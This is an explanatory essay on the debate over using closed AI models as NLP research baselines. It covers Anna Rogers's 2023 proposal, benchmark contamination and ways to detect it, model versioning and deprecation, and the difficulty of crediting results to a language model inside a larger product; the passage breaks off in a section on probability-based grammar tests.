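# Can closed AI models serve as research baselines? The debate among NLP academics

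## The proposed rule and the argument about fair comparison

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds and studies systems for handling human language, from machine translation to the large language models behind chatbots. Most NLP papers report experiments in which researchers test their system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. They compare its score with that of a baseline, an existing system, so that readers can judge the improvement. For example, a score of 76 is hard to interpret without knowing that the previous system scored 71.

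Since 2023, NLP researchers have argued over whether a closed model can serve as a baseline. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's website or API (the interface through which software sends prompts and receives answers). They cannot download it, and the provider usually keeps the training data and much of the design secret. The best-known case against such baselines is *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, an April 2023 post by Anna Rogers, an NLP researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen. Nine other researchers helped and gave feedback: Emma Strubell, Noah A. Smith, Roy Schwartz, Maarten Sap, Sasha Luccioni, Alexander Koller, Jesse Dodge, Leon Derczynski and Niranjan Balasubramanian. The post appeared on Rogers's site, Hacking Semantics, and in the online publication Towards Data Science.

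### From word2vec to GPT-4

For about a decade before the post, the field always had one model that everybody was talking about and that a prudent author included as a baseline. After 2013 it was word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, along with its rival GloVe. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, came next. A little over a year later, *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey that Rogers co-wrote, called BERT "a ubiquitous baseline". After BERT, it was OpenAI's GPT-3, then ChatGPT and GPT-4.

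Rogers sees two motives for including the popular model. One is that it is probably the strongest available, or at least a sensible yardstick, so beating it is evidence of progress. The other is that reviewers probably like it, so including it is safe. The more authors write about the popular model to please reviewers, the more reviewers come to regard it as indispensable. Rogers thinks the first motive was sound as long as researchers could make meaningful comparisons with the popular model. They could download, inspect and retrain BERT, but OpenAI released GPT-4 with a report of about a hundred pages that contained almost no technical detail.

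### The rule and its definitions

Rogers proposes a rule for reviewers and conference chairs: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." A requisite baseline is one whose absence reviewers treat as a reason to reject a paper. Authors may still include GPT-4.

Under the rule, a model is "open" if people can download it, run it offline (even if that takes serious computing power) and pass it on to others after the original provider has withdrawn it. Its makers must also support versioning and document the training data for each version. Any other model is "closed". A model is "reasonably reproducible" if its creators have published enough for others to rebuild it from the provided code and data with the specified computing resources, allowing for some variation from hardware, software, data that is no longer available and the randomness of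 training. Rogers's example is BLOOM, a multilingual model with up to 176 billion parameters. It qualifies as reasonably reproducible because its code is public and its makers documented the data, even though rebuilding it would take a supercomputer.

Rogers's definition of "closed" covers much more than models that can't be downloaded. Many current models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are open-weight but come without their training data, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). They therefore could not be required baselines under the 2023 rule, and an open-weight model whose makers do not even document the data is closed by Rogers's definition. A fully open model, whose training data and code are also public, easily qualifies. Michaelov, Arnett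 and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models in existence. In the rest of this discussion, "closed" refers only to models that nobody outside the developer can download.

### Three claims of different strength

Rogers makes three claims in the post that are easy to confuse. The most modest is the rule that nobody should have to compare their work with a closed model. The second is that such comparisons are uninformative even when authors volunteer them. The boldest, near the top of the post, is that as far as research is concerned closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". Simon Willison (2023), a software developer, linked to the post on 3 April under its own title and quoted both the rule and the boldest claim. He took the post to mean that papers comparing GPT-4 with other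 models lack replicability and credibility, which goes well beyond the rule.

Of the three positions, the proposed rule needs the least support. If comparisons with closed models are often hard to interpret, or cost more than some laboratories can afford, that is reason enough not to require them of everyone, even if they are sometimes instructive. The claim that such comparisons are uninformative depends on an argument about how researchers assign credit for a gain, which the next part of this section examines. The claim that nobody can study closed models needs further premises about unannounced changes and hidden processing of prompts and answers. Rogers does not hold to this last claim consistently, since the same post's discussion of AI ethics calls independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary".

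### Crediting a gain to a method

The most common kind of NLP paper proposes a method and reports that it improves on the best previous result. Rogers argues that a closed baseline undermines such a paper in three ways.

Researchers need to know that their method differs from the baseline. Suppose they have modified the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Without documentation of GPT-4, they cannot rule out that OpenAI made the same modification to it.

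Even if a method is new, researchers need to show that it caused the gain. A higher score can also come from a larger model, more or better training data, more careful tuning of the training settings, or a lucky random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). For a closed model, all of these are unknown.

They also need to know that neither system has been exposed to the test data before. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) extends this concern from the questions to the type of task, arguing that one model may outscore another because its training gave it more practice at that kind of test.

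Let *s*(*m*, *z*) be the score of a system, where *m* is its method and *z* is everything else about it, including size, data, tuning, seed and test exposure. If researchers run the same model with and without their new method, they measure *s*(new, *z*) − *s*(old, *z*). Since *z* is the same in both runs, the method caused the difference. If they subtract a closed model's score instead, they know neither its *m* nor its *z*, so they cannot tell what caused the difference.

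Suppose a new method raises an open model's score on a benchmark from 71 to 76, and a closed model scores 80. The five-point gain measures the method's effect, provided the authors tuned both versions with equal care and repeated the runs with several seeds. The closed model's four-point lead is not a test of the method, because that model may be fifty times larger or may even use the same method already, in which case its score would be evidence for the method. The lead does refute a claim that the new system is the best available on this benchmark, unless the closed model is ahead because it had seen the questions.

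If the method instead lifts the open model from 77 to 82, overtaking the closed model, the authors may say that their system won. Any suspicion that the closed model had seen the test would make the win more impressive. But they can still credit only the five-point gain to the method, and they would have known about that gain without querying the closed model.

So "uninformative" fits comparisons of methods but not comparisons of systems. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient records wants to know which system does better, whatever the cause. Rogers comes close to conceding this in an addendum of replies to objections. When asked how an author can ignore a closed model that obviously works better and still claim the state of the art, Rogers answers, "Don't." Such claims expire within months anyway, Rogers argues, so the author should claim only an improvement over the best open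 solution. This is honest, but it has a drawback that the post does not discuss. A technique may repair a weakness that stronger systems no longer have, and a reader who sees only the scores of 71 and 76 cannot tell.

BERT's history shows how easily researchers can credit an improvement to the wrong cause, and how openness helps others catch the mistake. By 2019 several newer models had overtaken BERT, including XLNet, which used a different training objective. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT. With the same objective and data, and little more than careful tuning, their reimplementation scored 78.3 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, compared with 76.3 for the original. They then trained for longer, in larger batches, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of Google's 16, and dropped one of BERT's two training objectives. The resulting model scored 88.5 on the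 leaderboard of GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, compared with 88.4 for XLNet. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been badly undertrained and that the source of the recently reported improvements was open to question, though they acknowledged that the rival methods might also gain from more tuning.

The episode supports both sides of the debate. BERT was an open baseline, yet comparisons with it misled people for a time. But outsiders could find the error because they could rerun the baseline under new conditions, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with GPT-4.

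Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for comparing models, while closed models would be adequate only in principle, if their providers solved several problems they currently leave unsolved. This is more lenient than the 2023 post, partly because Michaelov and colleagues use "comparison" to mean finding out which model does better. They discuss separately which design feature deserves the credit, a question for which weights alone may not be enough. They also warn that unknown overlap between training and test data remains a substantial confound for open-weight models. For a paper about a method, the invented example suggests that researchers mainly need to be able to apply their method to the baseline, which requires the baseline's weights more often than its training data.

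### What a closed model's score is good for

Rogers grants that model developers can learn one thing from GPT-4, which is that some unspecified combination of current methods and data can reach this level of performance. Rogers calls this "an upper bound or existence proof" and accepts that it may motivate research, but denies that it can be a point of comparison.

"Existence proof" is a better term than "upper bound", because a closed model's score of 80 shows that 80 is attainable but not whether 85 is. Strictly, the score is a lower bound on what is possible. It is an upper bound only in the loose sense that it is higher than the other scores in the table. Michaelov and colleagues accept the same use but warn that such an "upper baseline" is unstable. They compare it to the long-standing practice of reporting Google Translate's score in machine translation papers.

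Some authors now report closed models in this way. *RECIPE* (Seminara, Furnari and Torresani, 2026) trains open models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to predict the remaining steps of a practical task, such as repairing a bicycle wheel, from a partial video. Its main evidence is that training improves the score at every size by 7 to 8 points on the kinds of task used in training. It gives closed models' scores as an upper reference and says the comparison is unfair because of those models' size and undisclosed training data. As in the invented example, the paper reports both gaps and labels the one that does not test the method.

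### Benchmarks, model analysis, bias and efficiency

Rogers also discusses four kinds of papers other than those that propose methods. The objections differ, and some don't concern baselines.

The makers of a new benchmark want it to measure progress for at least a few months. If they or any other researcher sends the test questions to a provider that trains on user data, the provider's next model may score well because it trained on those questions, and the benchmark is no longer useful for measuring that provider's models.

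Model analysis papers report that a model can or cannot do something. When a closed model succeeds, the result may reflect its training data, which researchers can't inspect. People were surprised that ChatGPT could play chess, though badly, but they would have been less surprised if they had known it was trained on a great many chess games. When the model fails, the paper gives the provider a free list of cases to fix. This is a reasonable objection if the aim is to learn what the next model can do without such fixes, though a strange one if the aim is better products.

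Studies of bias face the same problem, because the provider is likely to patch the specific output that researchers expose without fixing the cause. Rogers cites DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which randomly inserted gender and identity terms to make its pictures look more diverse. Rogers recommends continuing to study closed systems in ways that a quick patch cannot defeat: experiments on whether users trust and check the answers, records of real harms, tests of how well a system serves different groups, and research on its effects on society.

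Finally, some papers offer a more efficient alternative to an existing model. Reviewers will expect the new model to perform about as well as the old one, which brings back every problem of comparison. If the old model is closed, nobody outside its developer also knows how much computation or energy its training used, which is what the new model is supposed to reduce.

One objection in the addendum applies to all of these. Researchers have reused models trained on uninspected text since word2vec, so why protest now? Rogers replies that people did protest, that OpenAI's own GPT-3 paper discussed benchmark questions in the training data at length, and that an old problem left alone for ten years amounts to "a decade of methodological debt". This is a good reply to complacency, but it doesn't single out closed models, since the debt includes every downloadable model whose training text nobody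 has inspected. The strict definition of "open" keeps the position consistent, but it also disqualifies much of what academics use.

### The restatement of 2024

A year later the definition had loosened. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on doubtful claims about language models, again recommend "not using 'closed' models as baselines". They give four reasons:

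- Undisclosed training data may contain the benchmark, which inflates the closed model's score and creates the impression that competing with it is hopeless.
- The practice makes unlike-for-unlike comparisons with black boxes seem normal.
- Other researchers can no longer reliably reproduce the evaluation.
- Academics do unpaid work for the provider and pay for the privilege, often from public grants, while laboratories that cannot afford the API fall behind. One American researcher told them of a laboratory that capped its spending on OpenAI's API at $10,000 a month and would otherwise sometimes have gone over.

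As alternatives they recommend models that are "open-source or at least open-access", such as FLAN-T5, BLOOM, LLaMA and Falcon. In a footnote they explain that openness has several aspects, whose importance depends on the research question. Mistral's architecture, for instance, is more transparent than GPT-4's, but its training data is not. Their standard is that researchers should use the most transparent options available. The 2023 post ruled out any model whose makers did not disclose its training data, but under the 2024 standard such a model can be a good baseline if nothing more transparent will do the job.

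The boldest claim of 2023 is also gone, since Rogers and Luccioni accept that some analyses of closed models are useful, such as audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). But their 2024 recommendation is stricter in one respect. They also advise authors not to rely on closed baselines even by choice, whereas the 2023 rule restrained only reviewers.

Not all four reasons support that further claim. The cost of access is a strong argument against requiring closed baselines, but it is a weak reason to object when authors who can pay want to make the comparison. The complaint about unlike comparisons is sound, but it applies well beyond closed models, as an example from the same paper shows. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 70.1% and Google's later PaLM scored 95.7%. Google disclosed that PaLM had some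 1,500 times as many parameters and had learned from more than 200 times as much text. Because both increased together, the published figures still do not show how much each contributed to the gain.

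## Test questions that may have been in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is one of the unknowns behind a closed model's score, because only the provider can search the training data.

### How test questions reach a provider

Developers collect most training text from the web automatically, and most benchmarks are on the web. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) point out that test questions can also appear in training text in a different form than in the benchmark. For example, if a benchmark asks a model to guess the star rating of an Amazon review, training text that includes the review's original page also includes the answer.

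Researchers can also leak test questions by testing a closed model whose provider trains on what users send. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, call this indirect data leaking. They suspect that the leaked data helps a model more than ordinary web text does, because researchers send each question with task instructions and sometimes with the correct answer. The instructions also make the questions harder for a provider to recognise and remove.

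As the 2023 post warned, one careless user can spoil a benchmark for everyone this way. Even a careful researcher who evaluates the provider's next model a year later cannot know that someone else has already sent in the questions. Jacovi and colleagues raise the same concern about any model that another developer trains on that model's outputs.

A provider's terms determine whether it may train on the test questions researchers send it. Until 1 March 2023, OpenAI reserved the right to train on data sent through its API. From that date it excluded API data by default, but it could still train on questions that researchers typed into ChatGPT. The change came late for some tests, since Rogers and Luccioni note that thousands of researchers may already have submitted their trickiest cases to GPT-3. By January 2024, OpenAI also let ChatGPT users opt out of training. Because providers can change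 their terms, Balloccu and colleagues advise researchers to read the current policy before every evaluation. Researchers still have to trust the provider to follow it.

### How leaked questions change a score

Let *c* be the share of a benchmark's questions that leaked into the training data, *a* the model's accuracy on questions it has not seen, and *m* its accuracy on the leaked ones. Then:

Observed score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*

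Suppose that 20% of the test questions leaked into a model's training data, and that the model answers 70% of the unseen questions and 95% of the leaked ones correctly. It scores 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75%. A model that had seen none of the questions and scored 73% would rank lower despite being the better system.

The leak has added *c*(*m* − *a*) to the score, which is 5 points here. Outsiders cannot correct for this because they see only the 75% score and don't know *c* or *m*. A clean model with 75% accuracy would get the same score, and so would a model that had seen 40% of the questions and answered 95% of those correctly but only 62% of the rest.

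By the same formula, even a large leak adds little to the score if the model can already answer nearly all the questions, because *m* is then barely higher than *a*.

### What researchers sent to ChatGPT

Balloccu and colleagues tried to measure indirect data leakage during ChatGPT's first year. They searched for papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found 255. They judged 212 relevant, of which 70 had passed peer review. In 90 papers, researchers had used the chat website, which exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For 142 datasets, more than 95% of the material leaked. Most of these papers predate the release of the ChatGPT API in March 2023, but some researchers kept using the website until September, often because it was free.

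These figures measure exposure and do not show that OpenAI trained on any of the material. They are also rough. Where a paper did not mention sampling, the reviewers assumed that the researchers had sent the whole dataset. Only about 6% of the samples came from what the papers identified as test sets or development sets (used to check a system while building it). On the other hand, the count misses unpublished experiments and anything researchers sent to GPT-3 through the API before the policy changed.

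The review's findings about comparisons do not depend on what OpenAI did with the data. Of the 212 papers, 101 did not compare ChatGPT with any open model or other method. Another 88 made unequal comparisons, typically by testing ChatGPT on a random sample and the alternatives on the entire benchmark. The remaining 23 made equal comparisons. Only 62 of the 212 stated which version of the model they used, which matters because providers update their models. Peer review did not solve these problems, since 30 of the 70 peer-reviewed papers made no comparison and 34 made an unequal one.

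Many authors tested ChatGPT on only 10 to 50 examples. With ten examples per system, two systems' scores must differ by at least 50 percentage points to be statistically significant, though Balloccu and colleagues put the threshold at just over 30. They assume Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability *p* of a result at least as unlikely as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. By convention, a difference is significant if *p* is below 0.05. If one system answers 6 questions correctly and the other answers all 10, the two-sided *p* is 0.09, so even a 40-point gap is not significant. A gap of 50 points can be, for example with scores of 5 and 10 (*p* = 0.03). If the scores are nearer the middle of the range, the gap must be 60 points, as with scores of 2 and 8.

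### Looking for contamination from outside

The simplest way to test whether a model was trained on a benchmark is to ask it for the questions. An investigator can name the benchmark and request an item, or supply the first half of an item and see whether the model completes it word for word. A long exact match is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, especially if it includes details that nobody could guess.

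OpenAI used this approach on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its strategy. In the cases that looked most serious, a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the original programmers' exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a problem and its solution from little more than an ID number. OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

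So outsiders can sometimes detect that a closed model was trained on test questions, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's and Google's models. But the audit did not establish what share of the problems had leaked or how many points the leak added to scores, and without those numbers nobody can correct the old scores. Contamination was only one reason for dropping the benchmark. Of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

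A variant of the completion test hides part of a question, such as an answer option, and asks the model to restore it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed correctly much less often on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks, as one would expect if the older questions were in their training data. They still guessed correctly on some of the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove that a model has seen the question.

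A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a model that fails to recite a benchmark may still have been trained on it. Models can learn from a text without memorising it. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies which found that models must see a text repeatedly to recall it word for word. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some providers also filter out answers that closely match the training data.

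Researchers can use statistical methods to look for subtler evidence that a model trained on test questions. One such method, dataset inference, compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of suspect questions with those it assigns to similar questions it cannot have seen. If the probabilities are consistently higher for the suspect questions, the model probably trained on them. This method doesn't work through an interface that returns only text, because it needs the model's probabilities.

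Even with that access, the methods are unreliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three of them on models for which the answer could be checked, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. Dataset inference wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training portions of two benchmarks, possibly because those portions differed in style or difficulty from the test portions used as the unseen questions. It also missed the training portion of a medical benchmark in every medical model tested. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that most detectors can do little better than chance on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

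### Fresh questions

Another approach is to write a new benchmark that closely resembles the old one. If a model scores lower on the new benchmark, its old score was probably inflated. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. To check that the new problems were no harder, they gave both sets to people to solve. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

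The results are the best evidence for closed baselines. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Leading closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the developers of leading models filter their data more carefully, or these models reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they were trained on the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop although its smaller ones did, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only one model.

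If they are right, the leading models may have been contaminated without much effect on their scores. That is good enough for a baseline, since a reader only needs to know whether the score is inflated. But the result may not hold for harder tests. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on GSM8k, so a leak could add at most a few points. It could add many more on a benchmark where the true accuracy is 50%.

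More recent tests on harder tasks are less reassuring, although they involve open-weight models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. A plausible cause is that the models had seen the original tasks in training, but the altered tasks may also be harder. GSM1k used trials with human solvers to check for a difference in difficulty between its school mathematics problems and the originals.

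A good score on fresh questions also does not prove that a model was never trained on test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained some versions of its French and English models on benchmark questions, and these versions did at least as well as the others on tasks that had not leaked extensively.

### Open weights are not open data

One objection is that many open-weight models have the same problem. Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on a public ranking in October 2024 and found that none had disclosed its training data.

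*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found a serious case of this problem among four open-weight base models, which developers have trained on large amounts of text but not yet turned into assistants. The test lets a model keep writing after it has answered a benchmark question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the benchmark's next questions and their answers, and even reproduced a typo ("examble") from the original. It produced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K this way, compared with 9% and under 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

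*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then gives every leaked question zero credit. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh because it removes *cm* from the formula and leaves (1 − *c*)*a*, so a model loses credit even for questions it could have answered without the leak. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91% to 17%, but only 20% of the questions can still earn credit. ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly, so the detected leak appears to have added only about 5 points. The true figure may be higher, because some of the remaining questions may have leaked without the model reciting them.

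The objection therefore holds against anyone who treats open weights as proof that a model wasn't trained on the test questions. Open-weight models still have two advantages. Researchers can test them on their own computers without sending the questions to the provider. The weights of a given version also stay fixed, so a question written after its release cannot have been in its training data.

Outsiders can search the training data itself when a model is fully open. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues did this with Olmo 3, a recent model in the OLMo family, in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They searched a 1% sample of the text from its initial training and all the data from the later training that turned it into an assistant. Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test questions and used a logic benchmark called ZebraLogic to evaluate the model,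 but the data for the last stage of training still contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's puzzles. The model's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leak probably caused the rise.

Olmo 3 was also contaminated, but outsiders could find the copied test questions, identify the training stage at which they entered and estimate their effect. Zarzecki and colleagues likewise needed fully open models to find out how often methods for detecting contamination fail.

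Even when a model's training data is open, researchers cannot always tell whether it included a test question. Rogers and Luccioni argued in 2024 that there was no good method for comparing test and training data beyond finding exact matches. Tools such as the ROOTS Search Tool, which searches BLOOM's training text, make it easier to look for a phrase, but a question can reappear in other words or with different names and numbers. This also weakens the argument that a benchmark is safe because it is new, since a newly written question may closely resemble one in the training data.

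Spiesberger and colleagues have since partly filled this gap. They converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, picked out the closest pairs, and had a language model judge whether the two texts in each pair were equivalent. They found reworded equivalents for more than three quarters of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. Filters that look for matching strings of words miss such copies. But the method relies on another model's judgement, and it is expensive, so they searched only a sample of the initial training text.

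Such near-copies can raise scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of some benchmark questions, its scores on certain benchmarks rose by about 20%, both on those questions and on unseen questions from the same benchmark. Scores on related benchmarks generally did not improve. A leak can therefore raise *a* as well as *m*, by teaching the model the benchmark's style of question. GSM1k would not reveal such a gain, because it was designed to match GSM8k's style.

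### Protecting the test

Since detection is unreliable, Jacovi and colleagues recommend keeping test questions out of the training data. They advise benchmark makers to put the test file in a password-protected archive and publish the password next to it. This would keep out web crawlers but not someone determined to cheat, and they assume that developers want clean tests too. They also recommend a licence that forbids others to republish the questions unprotected. OpenAI now gives similar advice about passwords.

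Encryption doesn't protect test questions once researchers decrypt them and send them to a provider. Jacovi and colleagues therefore advise against evaluating closed models unless the provider guarantees that it won't train on the questions. This advice often has the same effect as the 2023 rule, but its aim is to protect the benchmark for future users.

Another option is to publish the questions and keep the answers secret, so that researchers must submit their system's output for scoring. But developers may still collect the questions without realising that they come from a benchmark, and have someone answer them. Researchers also tend to avoid submitting their output. For five such benchmarks, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per benchmark whose developers had cited the benchmark but used its development set instead of submitting their results.

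Some benchmark makers now keep the questions secret as well. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, publishes a ranking and a few sample questions but withholds the test set. Outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro by reading the problems and their tests.

Researchers who evaluate a closed model must send their test questions to its provider, even if the test is otherwise secret. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to several providers by API, believing that providers do not usually train on data sent this way. As a precaution, they kept some extra questions private. They would not have needed this precaution for an open-weight model, since they could run it on their own machines.

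## What a changing and undocumented system can show

Even if a closed model has never seen a test question, readers still need to know what produced its score. Michaelov and colleagues, in the 2026 study already cited on comparing models, describe three obstacles:

- **Versioning:** the model behind a name can change or disappear.
- **Credit assignment:** a closed model is usually a language model inside a larger piece of software, so a result may not belong to the language model.
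- **Information restriction:** outsiders receive only text, while many tests need probabilities or the model's internal states.

### The model behind a name

Researchers who draw conclusions from a model's past answers assume that its name will keep referring to the same model, but a provider can change or withdraw the model at short notice. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its code-writing model. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University counted 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The count is rough because it misses papers published elsewhere and may include some that discuss Codex without using it.

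OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement for Codex. But if researchers repeated a Codex study with GPT-3.5 and got a different result, they could not tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differed. After complaints, OpenAI let approved researchers keep using Codex for a limited, unspecified period. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) overlooks this continued access, but it points out that many researchers now use closed models to grade other systems' answers, so a withdrawal can also make papers about open models impossible to repeat.

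An update is harder to notice than a withdrawal. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test in the final version of the study, they prompted the models to think step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were primes, and the other half were composites drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The larger of these changes is 33 percentage points, although Michaelov and colleagues cite a variation of "up to 60%" on this test.

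The June version of GPT-4 answered "composite" about 99% of the time, and always giving that answer would score 50%. It had also stopped showing its reasoning, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Telling the model to think step by step raised its accuracy by 24 points in March but made almost no difference in June.

The study's first version tested only prime numbers, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the same newsletter. They gave the same four models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". The March version had therefore scored better because the test contained only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, acquired in long and expensive initial training,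 from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost capability.

The 84% in the final version seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, since a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored only 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have such a factor, and more than half are even. The March model could have recognised many easy composites and still guessed "prime" for the hard ones.

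The change in behavior is a problem for a baseline even if the capability survived, because a paper reports how a model behaved with a particular prompt. A new system with 70% accuracy on this test would have scored below GPT-4 in March and well above it in June.

But Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, both available through the API at the time, so they did not catch OpenAI changing a model behind a fixed label. A paper that gave the date would have let readers test the same version for as long as OpenAI offered it. Michaelov and colleagues note that both versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available.

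### What providers now promise

Providers now give more warning than Codex users got. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. It may give only two weeks for preview models. In October 2026, however, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, which lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models.

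These periods give businesses time to switch, but they are short for science. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. OpenAI published the audit only in 2026, but after those dates outsiders won't be able to repeat it through the companies' standard APIs.

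Anthropic has taken some steps to limit the loss. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it through the API on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to keep other retired models available, because the cost grows with each model it serves.

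Michaelov and colleagues say providers would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give users reason to trust both arrangements. Dated versions and longer notice partly meet the first two conditions, but the retirement policies give users little reason for that trust. OpenAI's policy includes no promise that a dated version will stay the same until its shutdown. Anthropic's policy defines a "legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates, which suggests that active models may receive them. The versioning objection is therefore weaker than in 2023 for work that others check within months, but not for work they may want to check years later.

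### A language model inside a larger system

A language model, in the strict sense, calculates the probability of each possible next word. In a chatbot, the provider may also add a system prompt, standing instructions that users usually can't see, before the user's question reaches the model. The software may then search the web, call a calculator or generate hidden reasoning. A decoding procedure uses the model's probabilities to choose words, and a filter may change or block the answer.

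Suppose a closed system scores 95% on an arithmetic test and an open-weight model scores 80%. The closed system's language model may be better at arithmetic, or the system may have passed the sums to a calculator. Researchers who credit the language model with the 15-point lead could be entirely wrong. They could also wrongly credit it with differences that come from a system prompt, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably.

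An API gives researchers somewhat more control than a chat website, but not full control. Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the system chooses words, to 0.1 to make its answers vary less. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, along with two others that limit which words the system may choose. Michaelov and colleagues found that even where such settings exist, the major providers do not guarantee identical answers to identical requests.

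Providers could solve the problem by offering the language model without the surrounding software, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Otherwise, researchers can test the product as a whole. Michaelov and colleagues accept this in their discussion, provided the version is stable and nobody draws conclusions about why the product does well. Their summary table is stricter and requires the credit assignment problem to be solved before any comparison. The discussion is more convincing, because buyers like the hospital mentioned earlier do not need to know whether a calculator helped the model.

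### Tests that need probabilities

Grammar tests show why text alone is often not enough. To find out whether a language model has learned a rule of grammar, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to two nearly identical sentences:

- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

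*P*(sentence) = *P*(word 1) × *P*(word 2 | word 1) × … × *P*(word *n* | all earlier words)

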